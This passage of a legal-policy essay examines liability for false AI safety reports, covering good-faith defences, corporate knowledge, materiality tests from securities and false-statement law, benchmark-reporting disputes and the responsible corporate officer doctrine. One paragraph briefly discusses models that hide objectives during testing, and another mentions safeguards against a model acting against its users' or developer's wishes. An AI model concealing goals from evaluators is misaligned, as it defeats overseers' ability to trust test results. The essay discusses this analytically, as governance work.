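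The statute does not specify who has to prove good faith. In California civil cases, each side normally proves the facts essential to its own claim or defence, and a party that relies on an exemption usually has to show that it qualifies. Both sides could cite the California Legislature's analysis. One passage lists the clause among the changes that narrowed the bill and describes it as "exempting" certain statements. Another describes the clause as clarifying what a materially false or misleading statement does not include, which suggests that the state must disprove good faith as part of its case.

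The enacted clause is probably best read as requiring the developer to prove good faith. It is worded as an exception, and the developer has the emails and test records that would show what its staff believed. If the state had to disprove good faith, a company would benefit from keeping poor records.

It is also unclear whose good faith matters. A company has no mind of its own, and the clause does not specify whether a court should consider the executive who approved the statement, the employee who drafted it, or everyone who supplied information. A reasonableness standard is easier to apply to a company, because a court can ask whether its procedures for collecting and checking results were adequate, even if no single employee was dishonest.

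The FRONTIER Act combines "knowingly" with the same exception, which is odd because someone who knows that a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith. The exception might protect a developer that deliberately describes a biological test in misleadingly general terms to avoid revealing which pathogen it involved. Otherwise it seems to have little effect. Because courts dislike reading a clause as redundant, the government might argue that "knowingly" means only that the developer intended to make the statement, leaving the exception to protect honest mistakes. But courts usually assume that "knowingly" applies to the facts that make conduct wrongful, so the government would probably have to prove that the developer knew the statement was inaccurate.

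Other parts of the bill are stricter. A large developer would face a penalty of $10,000 a day for false information in its registration statement, and a very large developer could pay up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in its response to an assessment. Neither penalty mentions knowledge or good faith. Omitting them makes sense for a registration statement, since a company can easily check its own address and owners, but is harsher for a response to an assessment, which may involve contested judgments about safeguards.

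### When no one person knows enough

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report these withdrawals but did not. An appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew about the reporting rules and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. The court reasoned that large companies should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among their employees along with the work. In deciding whether the bank had acted wilfully, the jury could also consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

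Another appeals court refused to combine employees' knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company had certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The court overturned a verdict under the False Claims Act because the trial judge had let the jury add together what several employees knew. The court reasoned that if none of them knew the certification was false, combining the innocent facts each knew could not show that the company had lied.

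The disagreement is partly about the purpose of requiring knowledge. Combining what different employees know is sensible if the aim is to make companies organise their information properly. But it can also convict a company in which everyone was honest, which is a problem if the aim is to punish dishonesty.

Some securities cases take positions in between. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a court looked at the knowledge of the people who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. That test would cover an engineer who knowingly gave the drafter a false score, but not one who saw a bad result and had no part in the report. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), another court accepted that some falsehoods are so large that someone senior must have known. A missing test run will rarely be as obvious as the court's hypothetical example, in which General Motors announces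 that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none.

Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), covers people who use an innocent signatory. Anyone who wilfully causes another person to commit a prohibited act can be punished as if they had done it themselves. A manager who deletes a bad run, knowing that the chief executive will then certify false results to CAISSI, could be guilty even though the chief executive is not. This is true even if the internal form that the manager signs never goes to the government.

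But this does not help when nobody planned a deception. A duty to inquire helps in that case because it requires one person to gather the scattered information. In the model attestation, the signatory states that she made the inquiries described in Annex D. If she made none, she knows this statement is false, even if she honestly believes the test results. A prosecutor can prove that lie with her calendar and messages, without showing that she knew about the bad run.

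If the signatory asks, employees who know about the run must either disclose it or withhold it from someone who asked directly. Her question has to be specific, such as "Has any run of this test scored above the published figure?" An engineer asked "Are you comfortable with the report?" could say yes while thinking about her own part of the work.

Board meetings could have a similar effect. Stan reports that the six companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A committee can no longer say it was unaware of a run if it has seen the full list, but it learns very little from a summary alone.

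### One false report under each standard

Suppose an executive signs a report stating that testing found no dangerous capability. Three weeks earlier, an engineer who did not work on the report ran the biology problems with a different prompt, and the model scored 31%, above the threshold. She logged the score and assumed that her colleagues would see it. The executive had no warning and never asked whether there were other runs.

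The table assumes that the statement is false and material. The first five rows also assume a law that applies the standard to both the signatory and the company.

| Standard | Executive | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful | Not liable | Liable only if the court combines employees' knowledge and finds something like flagrant indifference |
| Knowing | Not liable | Liable if the court combines knowledge; otherwise not |
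| Wilfully blind | Not liable, because she suspected nothing | Same as for knowing |
| Reckless | Not liable unless she was aware of a substantial risk | Not liable unless someone responsible for the report was aware of such a risk |
| Negligent | Probably liable for not asking | Probably liable for not checking its own log |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Probably in violation; only a large developer pays the fine |
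| FRONTIER Act, transparency reports | Not covered | Depends mainly on whose knowledge counts |
| Section 1001, if the report went to CAISSI | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless a court combines knowledge and finds wilfulness |
| Section 1001, if she also signed that she had asked about all runs | Liable if she knew that lying about this was unlawful | Probably liable through her |

The engineer is not liable in any row, because she made no statement and did not try to deceive anyone. That would change if she had remembered the 31% and still signed a sub-certification saying that no run exceeded the threshold. If she had forgotten the 31% when she signed, she would be negligent at most.

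Small changes to the facts can matter as much as the choice of standard. If the executive had seen "31%?" in the margin of a draft and told the drafter to remove the comment without explaining it, a jury could find her wilfully blind. If she had asked about other runs and the biology lead had wrongly said there were none, she would probably not even be negligent.

The executive's liability also depends on the report's wording. "Our testing found no dangerous capability" covers all the company's testing, so the engineer's run makes it false. "The evaluation described above found no dangerous capability" might be literally true if that evaluation scored 12%. The executive could then have a defence under section 1001 even if she knew about the other run. SB 53 would be stricter, because it also bans misleading statements.

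A law on signed safety reports should probably reserve prison for signatories who knew of the falsehood or were wilfully blind to it. Few people would take the job if an ordinary mistake could send them to prison, and those who did might be the ones least worried about mistakes. But if the law had no other penalty, the executive in this example would benefit from never asking. A civil penalty for failing to make specified inquiries would remove that advantage without punishing her for every error in the report.

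The main weakness of this approach is that inquiries can become routine. An executive might send the same ten questions to the same people before every release and sign whatever they answer. The law can counter this by requiring her to compare the answers with the test logs, at least for scores near a threshold. In the example, an assistant making that comparison would have found the 31% in a few minutes. She would still miss a run that was never logged, and no knowledge standard would make her liable for it.

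## Deciding which errors are serious enough to count

A safety report of almost 200 pages is bound to contain mistakes, and most of them will not matter. Laws on false statements usually punish only material errors. SB 53, for example, bans "materially false or misleading" statements. It does not define "materially", so a court would probably borrow a definition from older law, which has one test for statements to officials and another for statements to investors.

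### Two legal tests

The leading case on statements to officials is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988). The government tried to revoke Juozas Kungys's American citizenship because he had lied about his date and place of birth when he was naturalized. The Court held that a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision.

The government does not have to show that the truth would probably have changed the result. Suppose the truth would have had a 30% chance of prompting an investigation, and the investigation would have had a 30% chance of revealing a reason to refuse citizenship. The combined chance is only 9%, but the Court suggested that a chance this low might be enough.

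Kungys still won on this point. The lead opinion asked what officials would have done if they had known the true date and place. Neither fact affected his right to citizenship, and nobody had shown that knowing them would have led officials to discover a fact that did.

Prosecutors use the same definition under section 1001. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 911 Materiality*, both sides accepted that definition in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995). The Supreme Court held there that a jury must decide whether a statement was material, because defendants have a right to a jury's verdict on every element of a crime. A signatory therefore cannot be certain in advance which errors will count.

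The test of materiality for investors comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). An omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. Disclosing the fact would have to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. A lower court had counted any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because frightened managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

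In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court extended this test to securities fraud. The company had denied that it was in merger talks, and the Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. This reasoning suits catastrophic risk, because a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people is important even though a 1% chance that it will crash is not.

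*TSC Industries* shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. The companies told TSC's shareholders that they would receive a "substantial premium" for their shares. At the prices in the document, the premium on ordinary shares looked like 22%. An investment bank's letter put a lower value on part of the payment, which cut the premium to 2%. The companies replied that the right comparison used share prices from a month earlier, which gave 14%. The Court left the dispute for a trial. A developer faces the same problem when it has to choose between a single-attempt score and a ten-attempt score.

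### Whose decision counts?

Both tests require a decision-maker, such as a shareholder who votes or an immigration official who grants citizenship, but a safety report on a website isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

In *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), the Tenth Circuit heard the appeal of a chemistry professor at the University of Kansas who had left his relationship with a Chinese university off a form he gave his employer. Two federal agencies were funding his research. The court assumed that the form was false but overturned his conviction because neither agency had a funding decision to make when he submitted it or afterwards. A dissenting judge thought the omission still counted because the agencies would want such information when awarding grants.

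A developer that lied to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models could make a similar argument, since the centre does not approve releases. Prosecutors could answer that its officials still had to decide what to test next and whether to warn other agencies. According to the Tenth Circuit, the official need not have relied on the statement or even read it, but the statement must have been capable of influencing a real decision. An AI law could avoid this argument by specifying which decisions officials use safety reports to make, such as whether to open an investigation.

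Customers are a poor audience for judging which errors are material, because most errors about catastrophic risk would be immaterial if only customers' decisions counted. A law firm that buys a model to summarise contracts, for example, has little reason to care whether the model could help design a pathogen.

The general public is too broad an audience for this test. Researchers, journalists, voters and people who live near a laboratory all use safety reports for different purposes, so almost any fact could matter to someone. Developers would respond by disclosing too much trivial information, as the Court feared.

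The developer's own release decision is the clearest standard, because its framework may specify what has to happen at each score. But the executives who make that decision may already know the correct figure, in which case the published report cannot mislead them. A law should therefore treat an error as material if the correct figure would have required a different decision under the framework. This standard depends on what the framework commits the developer to do, so a developer that promises nothing at any score could never make a material error.

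The best solution is to count an error if it affected a decision that the framework requires, or if an independent expert would consider it important in judging catastrophic risk.

### A score of 44% and a missing 53%

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The report gives a score of 44%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 54%. It omits another run in which the model solved 53 of the tasks after staff gave it better software tools.

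The omission is probably material under either test. The missing score is above the threshold, so it could change whether the company adds safeguards, and an expert would want to know that better tools made such a difference.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks, not the effect of using different tools. This weakens any argument by the company that it had already warned readers by reporting an interval that extended to 54%. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, a score of 44 leaves about a 12% chance that the model's true rate is above 50%. A score of 53 with the better tools raises that chance to about 72%.

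The company might also argue that the score difference is not statistically significant. If the runs had used separate sets of tasks, a gap of nine points or more would occur by chance about one time in five. But the runs used the same tasks, so if the model with better tools solved all 44 tasks it had solved before plus nine more, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about one in 250.

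A finding can be material even if it is not statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of the cold remedy Zicam for not disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The justices unanimously rejected that argument, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That a Drug's Adverse Event Reports May Be* (2011).

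Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* explains that statistical significance is still relevant after the decision and that companies do not have to disclose every report of harm. The Court put particular weight on a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, although the company had not conducted any. A developer would be in a similar position if it omitted the 53% and also claimed to have tested the model with the best available tools.

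The company's defence would be strongest if its framework applied the threshold only to the standard tools. The omitted score would then not require extra safeguards, but it would probably still be material to an outside expert, because attackers can choose their own tools.

Now suppose the model tried each task five times and succeeded in 60 of the 500 attempts. The report gives a success rate of 12.0%, but a marking error hid three more successes, so the correct rate is 12.6%. The margin of error is about three points or more either way, and both rates are far below 50%. The error is probably immaterial, because correcting it would not change any decision or give an expert reason for concern.

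A simple percentage rule would treat the wrong error as more serious. The correct score of 12.6% is 5% higher than the reported 12%, while a report that gives 49% instead of 50% is off by only 2%. Yet the smaller error could keep the company from adding safeguards.

Accountants have long used 5% as a rule of thumb for deciding whether an error in company accounts is material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts it as a first step but warns against relying on it alone. A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, affects compliance with regulations or increases managers' pay. The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a formal rule. Experts quoted in Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) say it has lasted well, although one of them, the former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, was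 its architect.

Some of these factors could make even the change from 12.0% to 12.6% material. If the previous model scored 12.3% and the report claims the new one is less capable, the error reverses the trend. The error would also look worse if someone had lowered the score deliberately. The SEC staff explain that intent can be strong evidence that someone thought the figure would matter, although it does not make an error material by itself.

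The seriousness of an error also depends on how precisely staff could have known the figure. They can count exactly how many times they ran a test, but can only estimate how much a model would help a novice, so a wrong count of runs is harder to excuse than an equally large error in the estimate.

### When an honest opinion misleads

The most important sentence in a safety report is often a judgment, such as "We believe the model gives novices no meaningful help." The model attestation requires the company to label judgments as such and give the main evidence for and against them. Without this rule, a court would have to decide how much a bare opinion implies.

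The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued too. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

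An opinion can still be misleading if the company hides facts about its basis. For example, a reasonable investor would assume that a company had made a serious legal inquiry before declaring its conduct lawful. That opinion could therefore mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. It would not mislead merely because one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

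Under this reasoning, a developer would be liable for the sentence about novices if it had never tested novices, or if its outside evaluator had found that the model helped them a lot. The company would not usually have to disclose every disagreement. But the number of people who disagree is a less reliable guide for AI tests than in the Court's example, because the one junior analyst who disagrees may be the only person who read the model's answers.

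A more specific opinion implies more research. The U.S. Supreme Court compared a chief executive who believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse with one who believes there are enough to meet demand. Readers would expect the first to have checked more carefully. In the same way, "we estimate that the model makes novices 8% more successful" suggests that someone ran a trial.

*Omnicare* interpreted a federal law on documents that companies file when they sell shares, so it does not bind a court applying SB 53. But the justices also relied on general principles of misrepresentation, which apply especially strongly when the speaker knows things the listener cannot find out, as AI developers do. SB 53's good-faith exception would still protect an opinion if the developer had acted reasonably in publishing it without more explanation.

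Omnicare argued that companies would stop sharing opinions if they could be liable for them. The Court doubted this, because companies want to persuade people to buy. That reasoning is less convincing for safety reports, since a developer can sell a coding assistant without giving any opinion about biological weapons. The law therefore has to require developers to give their judgment as well as its basis.

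Claims that a model lacks a dangerous property need particular care. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence cannot support the conclusion.

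The statement "our tests show that the model has no hidden objectives" could mislead readers even if the model has none and the developer sincerely believes the statement, because it implies a kind of proof that the tests cannot provide. The developer could avoid this problem by writing "our tests found no sign of hidden objectives, but could not rule them out."

### Common faults in evaluation reports

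The table applies the two tests to common faults, using the hacking test and its 50% threshold except where it describes something else.

| Fault | Probably material | Probably immaterial |
|---|---|---|
| Weak effort to draw out an ability | Staff tried one prompt, but the report implies a thorough search | The report describes the single prompt and draws no conclusion about the model's full ability |
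| Reporting only the most favourable run | Three runs scored 44%, 51% and 53%; the report gives only 44% | Three runs scored 11%, 12% and 13%; the report gives only 12% |
| Test questions leaked into training | The model refuses the dangerous requests in the test but answers reworded versions | Two questions leaked, and removing them leaves the score at about 12% |
| Earlier version tested | Later training raised the score from 44% to 52% | Staff changed only the product's name before release |
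| Undisclosed change in marking | Stricter marking cut the score from 53% to 44% | A corrected answer key raised the score from 12% to 13% |
| Missing uncertainty | The report gives 44% without an interval that extends past the threshold | The report gives 3% without an interval that ends at about 9% |

Weak effort is the hardest of these faults to judge, because a team can always try another prompt. The time a team had for testing gives readers some indication of its effort. Delaney and colleagues note that METR, an outside evaluator, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Knowing this helps readers judge the result better than knowing only that an outside evaluator tested the model.

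Changes in how a test is scored are easy to miss. The sample card that Dhar and colleagues compiled for an OLMo model lists "Exact Match" as the metric for one mathematics test and "Flex EM", a more flexible version, for another. If a developer switched between such methods from one release to the next, an ability could appear to rise or fall when the model had not changed.

The best-known disputes over developers' results concern general abilities, where companies want high scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, a company may prefer a low score, so the same methods could make the model look safer than it is.

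In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics competition. xAI had let Grok answer each question 64 times and counted its most common answer. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out their model's score under the same method. OpenAI's model did better than Grok 3 on first attempts. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Even if he was right, that would not help a reader decide which model was better.

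Two disputes in April 2025 were about which version of a model the developer had tested. Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different tests and that the results were "fudged a little bit". Briefly disclosing that a different version was tested is not enough when readers cannot tell that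 one version ranks second and the other 32nd.

OpenAI had a stronger defence in the other dispute. In December 2024, it announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, measured about 10% when OpenAI released the model the following April. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. Epoch had also used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's. The total mix of information was therefore better than the headline suggested. But if 20% had been the threshold for extra safeguards, readers would have needed to know which version produced which score.

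OpenAI also faced criticism in August 2025 for leaving 23 of the 500 tasks out of a software-repair test called SWE-bench Verified. It reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the other 477. If the omitted tasks count as failures, the score falls to about 71%, below the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. OpenAI had disclosed the smaller set in a note, explaining that it had checked those 477 tasks on its own systems. The note probably made the omission immaterial to experts, who could recalculate the score themselves.

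The February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safety directly. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cybersecurity, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against the wishes of its users or developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this one could. The two sides could disagree about whether OpenAI had truthfully claimed to follow its framework even if they agreed on every test score.

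### Fixing materiality in advance

Deciding each case separately tends to favour the company. Managers often judge accounting errors immaterial even when the errors far exceed 5% of earnings, commonly arguing that earnings were unusually low that year. The SEC usually accepts their reasoning. AI developers understand their tests much better than any regulator does, so they would probably have at least as much success in arguing that their errors are immaterial.

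A law can avoid some of these arguments by not requiring that errors about simple facts be material. In *United States v. Wells*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) held that a person can be guilty of knowingly making a false statement to a federally insured bank even if the falsehood is immaterial. The statute did not mention materiality, and the Court declined to add it. An AI law could treat a wrong model identifier or a missing run as a violation, however little it mattered. The penalty should be small, like New York's $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information about ownership.

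STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, gives regulators a good starting point for the list of required facts. It sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. This includes how staff marked the answers, what they did to draw out the model's abilities, and whether they tested the released version. It also includes the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Tests for other dangers would need some different entries, and a report could include every required fact and still describe a bad test.

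For larger penalties, the law could define materiality like this:

> An error or omission is material if correcting it would (1) move a result across a threshold in the framework in force when testing began; (2) change the score for a dangerous ability by at least 10 percentage points; (3) show that staff used a different model version, tools or marking rules from those reported, unless the company proves that this did not affect any conclusion; or (4) remove the main support for a judgment, or reveal strong evidence against it. Errors can be material individually or in combination. Any other error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that an independent expert would consider it important in judging catastrophic risk.

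The missing 53% meets the first condition, while the change from 12.0% to 12.6% meets none. The rule on combined errors matters because companies can make several small mistakes in the same direction. If three errors each lowered a true score of 51% by two points, the reported score would be 45%. Correcting any one of them would leave the score below 50%, but correcting all three would raise it to 51%. The SEC staff similarly tell companies to consider errors individually and together.

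Requiring the company to publish the 95% interval is better than extending the first condition to the ends of that interval, which would catch trivial errors. A score of 40% has an upper limit of about 49.6%, and a score of 41% has one of about 50.6%, so one wrongly marked answer that moved the score from 40% to 41% would count as material.

The first two conditions also miss some serious errors. If a report gives 3% when the correct score is 12%, the result changes by less than 10 points and stays far below the threshold, yet the model succeeds four times as often as reported. The final sentence of the definition is meant for cases like this, and it brings back some uncertainty only for errors that the numbered conditions do not cover.

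Developers could try to weaken the rule by changing their frameworks. If the rule uses the threshold in force when testing began, a company cannot raise it to 60% after seeing a score of 53%. A company could also remove numerical thresholds altogether, so the regulator should set default thresholds for companies that do not provide their own, and make them strict enough that a company gains nothing by omitting its own.

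A numerical rule would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the two sides disagreed about what the framework required. In civil cases, the law could have courts interpret an ambiguous framework against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. But in criminal cases, prosecutors would still have to prove that a statement was false under every reasonable reading, as they did in *Whiteside*, the Medicare case.

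The definition also covers errors that make a model look more dangerous than it is. A report that gives 53% when the correct score is 44% could lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards, or officials to spend months on the wrong model. The company should have to correct such an error, but a fine makes sense only if the exaggeration was deliberate. Otherwise developers would have a reason to choose the lower figure whenever they were unsure.

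## Holding managers liable without proof that they knew

An executive who signs a false safety report without asking about other test runs is not liable under any law that requires her to have known about them. But under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, a court can convict a manager of a violation she knew nothing about if she had the power to prevent it. Most of the cases, however, concern contaminated food or mislabelled drugs rather than false reports to an authority.

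### How the doctrine began

Dotterweich was the president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four.

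The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so a law against shipping bad drugs had to reach the people responsible for the shipment. In its view, Congress had chosen to put the risk on those who could at least find out whether the drugs were lawful, rather than on customers, who could not. The Court refused to list which employees counted as responsible and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress must say so plainly if it wants officers convicted when they had no idea anything was wrong.

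The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to Park about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too, and in January 1972 the FDA wrote to him again. Park consulted Acme's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner but still contained food that rodents had contaminated.

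Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive himself. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the judge had not told the jury that it could convict Park only if he had done something wrong. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction.

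According to the Court, prosecutors must show that the manager's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough. Managers have to look for violations and fix them, but their main duty is to set up systems that prevent them. The 1970 letter counted against Park because it had warned him that his system was failing, and the same people, apart from the head of the division, handled sanitation in both cities.

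The Court also recognised a defence for managers who were powerless to prevent the violation, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". A manager who raises it must produce some evidence, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent the violation. The defence is narrow. The Court noted that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent basic sanitation failures in 16 warehouses.

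Three justices dissented. They accepted that a manager could be guilty without knowing of the violation, but only if the jury found that he had at least been negligent. In their view, the trial judge had in effect told the jury to convict Park if it thought he was guilty. Judges still disagree about whether *Park* requires negligence. If it doesn't, a manager could be convicted for her staff's violation even though she was careful.

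### From a $250 fine to prison

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* makes it a misdemeanour to commit any act on the food and drug law's list of prohibited acts, punishable by up to a year in prison. The offence is normally a felony, punishable by up to three years, if the person has a previous conviction under the same law or intended to defraud or mislead. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) explains that prosecutors do not have to prove any intent for the misdemeanour. The statute sets a maximum misdemeanour fine of $1,000, but a general federal law now allows fines of up to $100,000 for individuals.

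In 2007 the drug company Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to a felony because employees had fraudulently marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals. Three senior executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims, but did not admit knowing about them. Each paid a $5,000 fine and received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. Together they had to give up about $34.5 million in pay.

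The health department then barred all three from federal health programmes for 20 years, and later cut the ban to 12. One of its two legal grounds was that their crimes related to fraud. The executives argued that a crime requiring no intent could not relate to fraud, but in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) the D.C. Circuit held that theirs did, because the employees' conduct was fraudulent. It still sent the case back because the department had not adequately explained the ban's length. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Time for Supreme Court Review of Corporate “Status Crime” Legal Doctrine* (2012) described the result as a lifetime exclusion for having held an executive's job while others broke the law. The foundation had supported the executives in court, but it was right that a minor conviction can do far more damage than the sentence suggests.

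In 2011, four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, received prison sentences of between five and nine months for the same misdemeanour, after the company had run unauthorised trials of a bone cement on patients. Thomas Higgins, one of those who got nine months, had taken part in the decisions to run the trials, so his sentence is weak evidence of what would happen to a manager who knew nothing.

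The Eighth Circuit dealt with that question more directly in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010, a salmonella outbreak that officials traced to the company sickened an estimated 56,000 people. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. The government agreed that it had not found anyone at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated.

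The trial judge nevertheless sentenced each of the DeCosters to three months in prison and fined them $100,000 each. Tests of the company's barns and hens had repeatedly come back positive since 2006, but the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The judge also found that the DeCosters had created a workplace in which staff felt comfortable bribing an inspector.

Two of the three appeal judges upheld the sentences. According to the main opinion, the sentences punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. Judge Raymond Gruender cast the second vote to uphold them only because he considered the DeCosters negligent. He agreed with the dissent that imprisoning managers purely for their subordinates' acts would raise serious constitutional problems. The decision therefore supports imprisoning a manager who should have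 known, but not one who took proper care.

In dissent, Judge Arlen Beam argued that nobody should go to prison without a guilty mind. He pointed out that the federal salmonella rules had taken effect only in July 2010, and that Dotterweich and Park had never faced prison. In May 2017, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*.

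Since then the doctrine has mostly produced fines and probation in food cases. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who sues food companies for people they made ill, found no public record of anyone going to prison on this theory after the DeCosters, though at least one sentence was never announced. The same article says prosecutors accused Paul Kruse, the former president of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, of hiding a listeria outbreak. His felony trial ended without a verdict in 2022, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal. Prosecutors had not been able to prove that he lied, so they fell back on the doctrine, and he later pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour and paid $100,000.

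Federal policy has also turned against such prosecutions. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, which calls strict liability offences, those that need no proof of knowledge or intent, "generally disfavored". A year later, according to the Marler Blog, the health department listed fourteen FDA regulatory offences and said it would evaluate alternatives to prosecuting the seven that are strict liability. The order may not cover the food and drug misdemeanour, because it concerns crimes created by regulations and a statute created this one, but prosecutors could still decide not to charge it.

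Prosecutors have continued to charge individuals in other ways. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports several prosecutions of individuals over medical devices in 2025. In March of that year, three executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty to felonies after the company concealed a fault that made its devices report too little lead in patients' blood. In *United States v. Winslow*, Johnson, a former FDA lawyer, treats the case as an example of the *Park* doctrine. But the head of quality assurance pleaded guilty to making false statements to the FDA, an offence that requires knowledge. A company that hides that its test results are falsely reassuring is much like an AI developer that understates a dangerous ability, and prosecutors did not need strict liability in this case.

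### When the violation is a false report

The rodents in Acme's warehouse made the food unlawful regardless of what anyone wrote about it. Purdue's case was closer to a false safety report, because false claims made the drug misbranded, but the crime was still putting that drug on the market. Someone who lies in a new drug application would normally be charged under the general false-statement law, which requires proof that they lied knowingly and wilfully.

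Reports about medical devices fall under a different rule. Section 331(q)(2) of the U.S. Code bans submitting any required report about a device or tobacco product that is "false or misleading in any material respect". The clause has no explicit requirement that the person knew the report was false, and none of the good-faith exceptions in the penalty section refers to this ban. Read together with *Park*, the clause would allow a court to convict a device company's president over a false report that she neither wrote nor knew was false. Gruender's opinion in *DeCoster* supports this reading. He observed that managers are convicted on the basis that they "caused" the violation, and that the statutory words that make this possible apply to every act section 331 prohibits.

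The same list treats other false statements differently:

| False statement | Does the ban require knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Required report on a device or tobacco product | No |
| Report by an accredited outside reviewer | No |
| Clinical trial information for the public registry | No |
| Certification that a company has met the registry's rules | Yes |
| Inspection report by an accredited outside inspector | Yes |
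| Supplier's signed guaranty that its goods are lawful | No, but a supplier that relied in good faith on its own supplier's signed guaranty is normally exempt |

Congress therefore protected the person who certifies compliance with the trial registry more than the person who submits the data. An AI law could also set different standards for different claims, with a stricter one for the list of test runs than for a judgment about what the runs mean.

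The guaranty is useful to a company that cannot easily inspect the goods it buys. If the company acted in good faith and has a signed guaranty from its supplier, it can avoid misdemeanour liability for shipping them. A business that builds a product on another developer's AI model could rely on a similar guaranty about how the developer tested it. But the exception does not cover forms signed by a manager's own staff. Park could not have protected himself by collecting a signed statement from every warehouse, so the doctrine avoids one weakness of sub-certifications.

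### Is it fair, and does it work?

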